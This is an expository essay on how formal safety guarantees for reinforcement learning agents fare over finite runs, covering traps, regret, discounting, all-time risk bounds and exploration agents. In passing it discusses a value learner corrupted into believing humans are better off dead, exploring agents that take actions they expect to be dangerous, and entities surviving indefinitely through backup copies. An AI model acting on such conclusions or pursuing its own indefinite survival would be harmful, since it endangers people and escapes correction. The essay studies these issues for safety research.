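# Which formal agent safety guarantees survive the move from infinite to finite horizons

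## Agents, horizons and the forms a guarantee can take

A safety guarantee for an artificial agent is a theorem stating that if the agent follows a given rule and its surroundings meet given assumptions, it will earn close to the highest possible reward, avoid some class of disasters, or accept correction from its operators. Most such theorems come from reinforcement learning theory, in which an agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour. Many describe how an agent that runs forever behaves as time goes to infinity. Actual agents run for a finite number of steps, and an early mistake can be permanent. Whether a theorem still implies anything about a finite run depends on its exact form.

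*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that keeps a probability for each hypothesis about its environment. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, updates the probabilities on what it has observed, and draws again. The paper proves that the expected gap between the agent's prospects and the best available shrinks to zero. The result holds for every environment in a countable class, which can be wide enough to include all computable environments.

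An operator who runs this agent for ten thousand steps cannot learn from the theorem how large the gap will be at the last step, or at any other. Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible for so wide a class. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), says that for optimality notions of this kind "any finite number of time steps are irrelevant". An agent that wasted its first ten thousand steps and only then began to learn would satisfy the theorem equally well.

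### Value and the effective horizon

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The *history* $h_{<t}$ is the record of everything before step $t$. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action, given the history. An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Situations need not repeat, and the environment need not restart after a failure. Much of the literature is restricted to Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next observation depends only on the current observation, called the state, and the current action.

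An endless sum of rewards is usually infinite, so theorists multiply the reward at step $k$ by a weight $\gamma_k$ and choose weights with a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The *value* of a policy, seen from a given history, is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right],$$

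where $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the average over what can happen when $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which turns the value into $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected sum of $\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. The optimal value $V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest that any policy could reach from the same history.

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step. Without it, the value of every policy would go to 0 and every convergence theorem would be trivial, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Value also counts only future rewards. After a disaster, $V^*$ is the highest value any policy could still achieve from that point, and it does not reflect the rewards already lost.

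The *effective horizon* is the number of steps after which the remaining weight falls to a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Under geometric discounting, the effective horizon for tolerance $\varepsilon$ and discount factor $\gamma$ is $\log\varepsilon/\log\gamma$, rounded up, and is the same at every step. With a tolerance of one percent, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 459 steps, 0.999 gives 4,603 and 0.9999 gives 46,050 (own calculation). An agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 places about 37 percent of its initial weight on rewards after step 10,000, which it never receives if the operator stops it at that step.

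Other weights make the horizon grow. With $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, the one-percent horizon at step $t$ is $99t$ steps, so the agent plans further ahead as it gets older. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) allows such weights partly because people also become less short-sighted with age, and partly because whether any agent can be optimal in the limit depends on how the horizon grows.

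### Traps and the Heaven or Hell problem

A *trap* is a set of states that no action leads out of and in which high reward is no longer attainable. An environment is *ergodic* if from every state some policy leads back to every other state. Cohen and colleagues use the word in this sense, and in such an environment, they write, "every mistake can be recovered from". (Usage varies. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* an ergodic environment is one where every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, and the weaker property goes by the name "weakly communicating".)

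However, the definition of ergodicity does not limit how long recovery can take. An environment can be ergodic even if returning from some state takes 20,000 steps, but in a run of 10,000 steps that state is as bad as a trap. The same problem arises with discounting in Leike and colleagues' regret theorem, which requires the loss from repairing a mistake to become small over time. Under geometric discounting, the horizon never grows, so being able to recover from every state does not ensure this.

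The standard example of how traps affect a learner appears in Marcus Hutter's 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent must choose between two doors. Behind one (Heaven), it receives reward 1 at every later step, and behind the other (Hell), it receives reward 0 at every later step. The left door leads to Heaven in environment $\mu_1$ and the right door does in $\mu_2$, but nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes the two environments. It can find out which one it is in only by going through a door, and it cannot come back.

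Over $T$ steps, an agent that goes left loses nothing in $\mu_1$ and $T$ units of reward in $\mu_2$, and the reverse holds for an agent that goes right. An agent that tosses a fair coin loses $T/2$ on average in each, and no other rule has a lower expected loss in the worse of its two environments (own calculation). More computing power does not reduce this loss, and a longer run increases it in proportion to $T$.

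Any positive theorem about an unknown environment therefore needs an extra assumption to get around this example. Plaut and colleagues sort the existing work by its assumption. Most authors assume that all errors are recoverable, either because the environment is ergodic or because someone resets the agent from time to time. A smaller group assumes that the agent knows in advance what is dangerous. The rarest approach is to provide a *mentor*, a supervisor whom the agent can ask to choose or demonstrate an action.

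### Three things that can be finite

"Finite horizon" can refer to the run, the agent's objective, or the look-ahead of a planner or verifier. In a *bounded run*, operators judge the agent only up to step $T$, without changing its policy or goals. With a *bounded objective*, rewards after a fixed step have zero weight in the agent's own value, so nothing later affects its choices. In a *bounded check*, a planner or verifier looks only $H$ steps ahead, although both the run and the objective may extend further.

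An invented example shows how they differ. An agent with discount factor 0.99 manages a fish pond. At the first step it can commit to emptying the pond, which yields reward 1 for 100 steps and 0 forever after, or to fishing moderately, which yields ½ at every step. Emptying the pond has value $1-0.99^{100}$, about 0.63, against 0.50 for moderation, so the optimal policy empties the pond.

Near-optimality survives a shorter look-ahead. By a lemma in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, ignoring everything after $H$ steps changes the value of any policy by at most $\Gamma_{t+H}/\Gamma_t$, which is $\gamma^H$ under geometric discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a planner that looks 459 steps ahead therefore loses at most one percent of the attainable value. In this case it loses nothing, because it also empties the pond.

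Over 10,000 steps, the same policy collects 100 units of reward, where moderation would have collected 5,000. The policy is still exactly optimal for its discounted objective, but the shortfall grows by half a unit with every further step. Leike and colleagues note more generally that where the environment does not allow recovery, even the optimal discounted policy can lose an amount of reward proportional to the length of the run.

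An agent can also be too far-sighted for the length of its run. Over 150 steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 fishes moderately and gets a total reward of 75, whereas emptying the pond would yield 100. A verifier that checked only the first 100 steps for zero reward would pass the pond-emptying policy, which fails at step 101.

### Regret

The shortfall in the pond example is a case of *regret*, the gap between what a reference policy would have achieved and what the agent achieved. When the reference is the best policy for the run, regret is

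$$R_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right].$$

Rewards are not discounted, and each policy faces the consequences of its own actions from the first step. This makes regret a much stricter measure than the value gap. An agent that has entered Hell has regret $T$, but its value gap from then on is zero because no policy could do better from that state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly.

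Learning theorists usually count an agent as successful if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that the average regret per step, $R_T/T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear and comes to 100 units over ten thousand steps, which could be ten thousand losses of 0.01 or a hundred losses of 1. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object to using regret as a measure in medicine because it does not distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects. To avoid irreparable errors, Plaut and colleagues set a stricter target, *subconstant* regret, meaning that the total regret over the whole run goes to zero as $T$ grows.

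The reference policy also varies between papers. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, who need not be optimal. Kosoy keeps the optimal policy as the reference but discounts the rewards and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. This version has no run length $T$, and a longer horizon corresponds to a discount factor closer to 1.

### Limit, fixed-length and all-time guarantees

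Let $L_T$ be the loss up to step $T$ in a single run, such as its regret or number of failures. Let $F(T,\delta)$ be a bound that may depend on the run length $T$ and a permitted error probability $\delta$.

| Form | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | For every tolerance there is some step after which the value gap stays within it | $\forall\varepsilon>0\ \exists t_0\ \forall t\ge t_0:\ V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\le\varepsilon$ |
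| Fixed-length | For every run length, the loss at that length exceeds its bound with probability at most $\delta$ | $\forall T:\ \Pr[L_T>F(T,\delta)]\le\delta$ |
| All-time | The loss exceeds its bound at any point whatever with probability at most $\delta$ | $\Pr[\exists T:\ L_T>F(T,\delta)]\le\delta$ |

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the limit form shown here under the name strong asymptotic optimality. In stochastic environments, the statement holds with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent that meets it in every computable environment, provided the agent's effective horizon is bounded. The step $t_0$ may depend on the environment, the tolerance and chance, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, gives the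 usual defence for not setting a deadline. An agent needs time to learn, and how much depends on the environment, so no single finite deadline would be fair across all environments.

In a fixed-length guarantee, the bound can depend on $T$, and often the agent can too. Plaut and colleagues assume that the run length is known from the start, and their algorithm can use it. Kosoy likewise has to tune the algorithm to the discount factor. Their results have the form "for every $T$ there is an agent and a bound", which is weaker than "there is an agent such that, for every $T$, there is a bound". If an operator extends a run partway through, the guarantee for the new length may therefore apply to a different agent from the one deployed.

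All-time guarantees move "for every $T$" inside the probability, which can make them much stronger than guarantees that bound the probability at each step separately. Suppose a machine fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently of the past. It satisfies the guarantee "for every step, the chance of failure at that step is at most 0.0001", but its chance of failing at least once in ten thousand steps is about 63 percent, and that chance approaches certainty as the run grows (own calculation).

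Statisticians see the same effect in experiments that they monitor as the data come in. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) repeatedly simulated sequences of 100,000 random draws. When they used 95 percent confidence intervals that were valid at each moment separately, the chance that at least one interval missed the true value grew past the nominal 5 percent. They instead propose a sequence of intervals that has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at every moment simultaneously. These intervals are less than twice as wide as the original ones.

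Many such bounds rely on Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts with one coin in a fair game, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding twenty coins, however long the game lasts. In general, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average reaches $1/\delta$ at some time with probability at most $\delta$. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the inequality to the estimated probabilities of an MDP, so the error bound holds whenever the checking stops.

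*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the clearest all-time result for agents. Designers can make its agent cautious enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, it never causes a given event that has not happened before. The paper's performance theorems hold only in the limit, so one agent can have guarantees of different forms for different properties.

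A limit guarantee and a bound on regret do not imply each other. Leike and colleagues describe an agent with two levers, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, which pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses 14 units over ten thousand steps, and its loss over a run of any length is at most logarithmic in that length. But its value never converges to the optimum, because it falls short by at least $1-\gamma$ each time the agent pulls the bad lever. An agent that pulls the bad lever for the first ten thousand steps and the good one from then on does converge, but it earns nothing during those first ten thousand steps.

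## What happens to each form of guarantee when the run is cut short

### Discounted value

The bound on what a planner loses by ignoring the distant future has a short proof. Suppose the planner counts only the next $H$ rewards after a history $h_{<t}$, and write $V^{\pi,H}_{\mu}$ for the value it computes. It leaves out the sum of weighted rewards from step $t+H$ onwards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so that sum lies between 0 and $\Gamma_{t+H}$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ gives

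$$0\ \le\ V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi,H}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\ \le\ \frac{\Gamma_{t+H}}{\Gamma_t}=\gamma^H,$$

where the last step assumes geometric discounting. This is the complete proof of the truncation lemma in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and it holds in every environment, with or without traps.

Keeping the error within 1 percent therefore takes one effective horizon of look-ahead, which is 459 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and 4,603 for $\gamma=0.999$. Tightening the tolerance from 1 percent to 0.01 percent only doubles the look-ahead (own calculation).

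The bound also lets theorists extend finite-horizon results to infinite horizons. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025) analyses an algorithm that estimates an MDP from samples and then plans in the estimated model over an infinite horizon. Only the proof, not the algorithm, uses a copy of the MDP that stops after finitely many steps, late enough that stopping accounts for at most a quarter of the permitted error.

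A planner that picks the best plan for $H$ steps and keeps to it loses at most $\gamma^H$ of value, because its plan does at least as well as the optimal policy over those $H$ steps and later rewards cannot be negative. If the planner instead replans $H$ steps ahead at every step, it can lose up to $\gamma^H$ each time, and the discounted total can reach $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 459 steps of look-ahead, that bound is 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. Lowering it to 0.01 takes 917 steps (own calculation). A look-ahead that changes over time can do even worse. According to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an agent that at step $k$ plans up to step $k^2$ may perform very poorly.

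The same bound applies to harm. A companion lemma in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that two policies that act identically for $H$ steps have values within $\gamma^H$ of each other, whatever they do afterwards. If an optimal policy with $\gamma=0.99$ is altered to earn nothing after step 459, its value at the first step is still within one percent of the optimum. A guarantee of near-optimal value only at the start therefore does not exclude this policy, but a guarantee after every history does, provided something better is still attainable at step 460.

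With $\gamma=0.99$, a disaster that wipes out all reward after step 1,000 lowers the value at the first step by at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. One unit of reward at the first step adds 0.01, so the agent would accept the disaster in exchange for an extra 0.005 units of immediate reward. With $\gamma=0.999$, the same disaster can lower the value by 37 percent of its maximum, but one that begins after step 10,000 can lower it by only about 0.00005 (own calculation).

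Safety estimates based on simulation also miss harm that occurs after the simulation ends. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how critical a moment is by an average reduction in reward, and simulates only $h$ steps ahead. If the distribution of rewards does not change over time, the simulation misses a fraction $\gamma^h$ of the reduction on average, and the paper uses this fraction to choose $h$. Delayed harm violates that assumption. If a mistake starts to reduce reward only after $h$ steps, the simulation misses the entire reduction, however small $\gamma^h$ is.

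Short-sightedness can occasionally help. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, weighs every computable environment by its simplicity. Badly chosen initial beliefs can keep it from ever exploring, because it expects any departure from its routine to lead to Hell. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes that with a horizon of one step, AIXI is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". This short-sighted version does learn to predict sequences, but it would be just as indifferent to a real Hell.

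### Limit guarantees

A sequence that converges to zero still does so if its first million terms are replaced. The argument for agents needs a little more care, because early actions change what happens later. A short construction settles the question for the value gap under geometric discounting (own proof).

Let $\pi$ be a policy whose value gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Suppose a second policy acts arbitrarily for $N$ steps and then runs $\pi$ from the start, ignoring those steps. The environment that remains after $N$ steps of a computable environment is also computable, because a program can store those steps as fixed data. The theorem about $\pi$ applies to the remaining environment, so the second policy's value gap also goes to zero.

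Since $N$ has no upper limit, we can set $N=T$ for a run of length $T$. The new policy can then behave as badly as possible throughout the run and still satisfy the theorem. It can even enter Hell at the first step, since the value gap there is zero.

Sublinear regret is a slightly stricter guarantee. Replacing $N$ steps directly adds at most $N$ units of regret, and $N/T$ goes to zero as the run length $T$ grows. But if the agent enters a trap during those steps, its regret grows in proportion to $T$ and the guarantee becomes false. A theorem of this form therefore rules out some early disasters, though it gives no figure for the regret at any particular $T$.

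Statisticians have long argued about the same weakness in large-sample theorems. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT or Sample Size*, describes an estimator that returns 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and the maximum likelihood estimate otherwise. This estimator and maximum likelihood have the same large-sample properties. Geyer quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam as saying that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

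Le Cam advised treating such theorems as suggestions and checking them on the case at hand, which Geyer does by simulation. In a genetics example, the large-sample approximation needed a correction with 500 individuals but not with 2,000. An operator can also simulate an agent, but the method depends on the truth lying within the range of cases simulated, and it would not reveal a trap missing from the simulator.

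A limit guarantee becomes informative about a finite run once someone supplies the step $t_0$ at which the agent has become good enough. Suppose that from $t_0$ onwards the normalised, discounted gap in expected reward between the best policy for the run and the agent stays below $\varepsilon$. A lemma in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* then bounds the undiscounted regret:

$$R_T\ \le\ t_0+\varepsilon\,(T-t_0+1)+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_T(\varepsilon).$$

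For $T=10{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the last term is 468. Regret is then at most 1,558 units out of a possible 10,000 if $t_0$ is 1,000, and at most 9,478 if $t_0$ is 9,000 (own calculation). The condition is stronger than a small value gap, because it compares the agent with a policy that has avoided the agent's earlier mistakes. If the agent fell into Hell, no $t_0$ would satisfy the condition.

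A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bound guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's value gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ on at most $C(\varepsilon,\delta)$ steps. For finite MDPs, the best such bound that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites grows with the number of possible transitions divided by $\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 100 million steps for each possible transition (own calculation). The value gap could therefore exceed $\varepsilon$ on every step of a ten-thousand-step run without violating the bound.

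### Risk per step

Let $p_t$ be the probability of a catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through $T$ steps is the product

$$S_T=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

The steps need not be independent, because each $p_t$ is conditional on survival up to that point. If the risk is the same at every step, $S_T=(1-p)^T$, so the machine with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step survives 10,000 steps with probability $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37 percent.

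An operator who will accept a total risk of 1 percent over 10,000 steps needs a per-step risk of $p=1-0.99^{1/10000}$, which is about one in a million. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone takes about 300 complete runs without a catastrophe. The same agent's total risk rises to 9.6 percent over 100,000 steps and 63 percent over a million (own calculation).

As *Survival Strategies* (2008) points out, if the chance of surviving each period is constant and below 1, the chance of surviving forever is zero. An all-time guarantee requires the risk to fall fast enough that its sum over all periods is finite. Let $p_t$ be the risk in period $t$. Since $1-x\le e^{-x}$, the probability $S_T$ of surviving the first $T$ periods is at most $e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_T)}$, which goes to zero if the risks have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, then from some period onwards the remaining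 risks add up to less than one half, so an agent that reaches that period survives from there with probability above one half. If no $p_t$ equals 1, the agent also has a positive chance of reaching that period, and therefore of surviving forever.

The sum of $1/t^2$ over all steps is $\pi^2/6$, so setting the risk at step $t$ to $p_t=0.01\times 6/(\pi^2t^2)$, about $0.0061/t^2$, keeps the total risk below 1 percent however long the run lasts. The table compares this with a constant risk and with one that falls as $1/t$ (own calculation).

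| Risk at step $t$ | Risk at step 10,000 | Total over 10,000 steps | Total over 1,000,000 steps | Total forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.000001005$ | 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| $0.01/t$ | 1 in a million | 9.3% | 13.4% | 100% |
| $0.0061/t^2$ | 6 in 100 billion | just under 1% | just under 1% | just under 1% |

The schedule with a finite sum allots 94 percent of its total risk to the first ten steps, and by step 10,000 it requires the risk per step to be more than 16,000 times lower than the constant schedule does. An operator may not need a schedule this strict. The risk of $0.01/t$ in the middle row has an infinite sum, so a catastrophe is certain eventually, but the total risk reaches 50 percent only after nearly $10^{30}$ steps.

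Redundancy can make risk fall. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) considers an entity that keeps copies of itself and replaces any it loses. Each copy independently disappears with probability $\mu$ per period, so all $N$ disappear in the same period with probability $\mu^N$. If the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, and fast enough, these probabilities have a finite sum and the entity has a positive chance of lasting forever. When each copy has a 10 percent risk, $2\log_{10}t$ copies reduce the joint risk to $1/t^2$. That takes eight copies at period 10,000 and two more for each tenfold increase in time (own calculation).

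This result depends mainly on the copies failing independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to be events that destroy every copy at once. If the probability of such an event does not fall towards zero, no number of copies makes indefinite survival possible. Redundant safety monitors that share a flaw would have the same problem.

### Guarantees that something never happens

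An all-time bound of $\delta$ on the probability of a catastrophe also holds for every run length. A catastrophe that has happened by step $T$ has also happened by every later step, so the probability of a catastrophe by step $T$ never falls as $T$ grows, and its limit is the probability that one ever happens. The bound still holds if the operator decides when to stop while the run is under way.

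A bound on finite runs carries over to the infinite run if one agent satisfies the same bound at every length. If its chance of causing a catastrophe by step $T$ is at most 1 percent for every $T$, its chance of ever causing one is also at most 1 percent. A bound that grows with the length of the run may not carry over. For example, a bound of $T/1{,}000{,}000$ is useful for a run of ten thousand steps, but it reaches 1 at a million steps and guarantees nothing from then on. The bound may also fail to carry over if a different agent satisfies it at each length. For every $T$, there is an agent that behaves perfectly up to step $T$, and so is safe for a run of that length, but causes a catastrophe at step $T+1$ (own argument).

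A catastrophe is permanent, so if the probability that one has happened so far were at most 5 percent at every step, the probability of one happening at any point in the run would also be at most 5 percent. A confidence interval, however, can miss the true value at one step and contain it again at the next, which is why the misses in the simulations by Howard and colleagues added up.

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on pessimistic agents, doubted that anyone could prove an agent safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Cohen had earlier shown that a certain agent becomes harmless in the limit with probability 1, and wanted a result that covered its whole lifetime. Cohen's forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* considers an agent that learns what people value from evidence, and assumes that it interprets the evidence correctly. Such an agent can come to believe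 almost anything about human values, depending on what it observes, and some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and with some positive probability they flip exactly the bits that produce this sequence. The agent is therefore not safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

Cohen still expects the agent to be safe in the limit, because the proportion of flipped bits settles at a very low level and a competent learner can allow for that much noise. Cohen is also willing to accept the risk of such a freak event. In the post, the event raises the question of what designers should aim for if certainty is unattainable and safety in the limit is too weak.

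Some of the comments below the post discussed the phrase "not safe with probability 1". It can mean that the agent is certain to be unsafe, or that its probability of being unsafe is above zero. Cohen confirmed the second reading. This makes the conclusion correct but very weak, because it holds whether the probability of being unsafe is $10^{-1000}$ or 0.9. No physical computer meets a standard of exact certainty, so the standard cannot help anyone choose between two designs.

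Joseph Greenwood objected that the bits have only the finite lifetime of the universe in which to flip, so an event can be possible without becoming likely. Greenwood also expected that an agent with more data would need more false data to change its mind, which matters more for an endless run. If a fixed number of flips were always enough, the risk per step would not fall, and the agent would eventually be misled. If the number needed grows with the agent's experience, the risk per step shrinks like the risk of losing all the backup copies, and logarithmic growth in that number can be enough to keep the sum of the per-step risks finite. This helps only where the flips have to create false evidence, because a flip that directly changed the agent's stored conclusion or its program would not become harder as evidence accumulated (own argument).

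Another commenter objected to the title because Cohen had shown only that stronger results did not yet exist. The commenter proposed a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal by time $T$ except with a stated probability that shrinks as $T$ grows, and thought such a bound was plausible for MDPs but probably unattainable in general environments. The bound would give a rate instead of only a limit, but it would not restrict what the agent does before $T$, and Cohen worried that a single early mistake could be fatal.

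Another reply said that delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent hands uncertain decisions to an adviser, is already safe, and not only in the limit. The discussion that followed was mainly about whether mistakes are reversible. One participant suggested assuming that the adviser's behaviour never leads too far from the best course, with distance measured by the time needed to return to it. Someone objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The response was that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately. For a fixed run, we need to quantify "approximately", because even a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of an irreversible mistake makes one more likely than not within ten thousand steps.

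## Agents proved optimal only in the limit

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the value gap to go to zero in every environment of a class. Lattimore and Hutter also defined a *weak* version, which requires this only of the average gap:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<k})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k})\right]\to 0.$$

The weak version permits infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they take up a shrinking share of the time. An agent that acts badly on 100 of its first 10,000 steps and on 1,000 of its first million can still qualify.

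Under both versions, an agent in a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is unavoidable for learners in non-ergodic environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that traps can even make weak optimality easier to achieve, since an agent can steer into one where the best policy is simple, however low the rewards there are.

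### What the discount function allows

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent with a computable discount function is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their proof uses two actions. In environment $\mu$, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually choose "up" almost all the time. After some step $T$, it never again chooses "down" enough times in a row to use up a quarter of its remaining discount weight, which would take 29 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ (own calculation).

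Environment $\nu$ matches $\mu$ up to step $T$. After that, a run of "down" of the required length unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never completes such a run, so its observations are the same in both environments and it keeps earning at most ½. A policy that always chose "down" would have a value of at least ¾, so the agent's value gap in $\nu$ never falls below ¼.

This argument need not apply to an agent that acts at random. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, even though the probability goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues constructed an agent in 2019 that can be strongly optimal in this way, even in stochastic environments.

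The problem is harder for far-sighted agents. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal with the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, under which the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Finding the hidden reward can then require exploring without a break from step $t$ to step $2t$. If the agent keeps making such attempts, they take up a fixed fraction of its life and its average gap does not go to zero, but if it stops, it misses the reward.

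Computability is a further obstacle. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that runs the same program and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. The policy gets no reward there, so it is not even weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues add that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, even if it uses random numbers. Guarantees this broad therefore describe idealised agents, and an agent that can be built needs a narrower class of environments.

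### How the agents explore

Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. It works through a fixed list of environments and acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At step $k$, it also has probability $1/k$ of starting a burst of $\log k$ random actions.

Optimality in the limit implies little about a finite run, as the proof shows. Suppose the agent's current model is wrong in a way that loses half of the maximum value, with $\gamma=0.99$ and two actions. The proof relies on a burst that covers the effective horizon for that tolerance, 69 steps, and happens to match the optimal action at every step. Bursts reach this length around step $10^{30}$, and each one then succeeds with a probability of about 1 in $6\times10^{20}$. In the first 10,000 steps, the agent starts about ten bursts, none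 longer than about ten steps (own calculation). The agent may discover the error much earlier in an easy environment, but the theorem does not depend on that.

Thompson sampling explores by acting on hypotheses that may be false, each for one effective horizon. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps sampling it, and acting on hypotheses that overestimate reward refutes them. The expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, but Leike and colleagues also proved that the agent is not strongly optimal. In their counterexample, a detour may become rewarding after some unknown step $k$, or never. The agent cannot rule out a late $k$ without taking the detour, so it keeps taking it forever, and each time its value falls short of the optimum by at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$.

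Whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal was left open, although Cohen and colleagues later list it as weakly optimal. An expected gap that goes to zero does not by itself settle the question, because the probability of a mistake can shrink at every step while the long-run average gap in a single run fails to converge.

Leike and colleagues also describe a case in which this kind of exploration loses a lot of reward. An agent faces $n+1$ levers. The first always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, exactly one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an agent that maximises its expected discounted reward pulls the first lever forever and loses $\varepsilon n$ units over $n$ steps. Thompson sampling, unlike this agent, is optimal in the limit, but it tries about half of the other levers before it finds the best one. With $n=10{,}000$, a discount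 factor of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the first agent loses 50 units, while Thompson sampling loses about 5,000 even if it drops each bad lever after one pull (own calculation).

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014, estimates how much a policy would change its beliefs, a quantity called *expected information gain*. When the gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, BayesExp explores by following the most informative policy for a while. Otherwise it maximises reward. If its initial beliefs have finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount of information to gain, exploration becomes rarer and the agent is weakly optimal. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

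Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the strongly optimal agent from Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length $m$ and follows the most informative $m$-step expedition with probability

$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. Inq does not commit itself to finishing an expedition. It makes a new random choice at each step, so it completes a ten-step expedition in this way with probability at most $(1/1100)^{10}$, or about $4\times10^{-31}$ (own calculation). Cohen and colleagues accept the inefficiency because the agent's value would keep dropping if it could get locked into long expeditions.

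Their proof contains a bound on exploration over the agent's whole life. If $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true environment and $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ the entropy of the initial beliefs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\rho_t^{\,m+1}\right]\le\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

For 100 equally likely environments, with $\eta=1$ and one-step expeditions, the bound is 460. The agent could explore with probability 0.2 at each of 10,000 steps and stay within it, since $10{,}000 \times 0.2^2 = 400$. When the class contains all computable environments, an environment's initial probability shrinks exponentially with the length of its shortest program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound exceeds $10^{300}$, up to a constant factor (own calculation).

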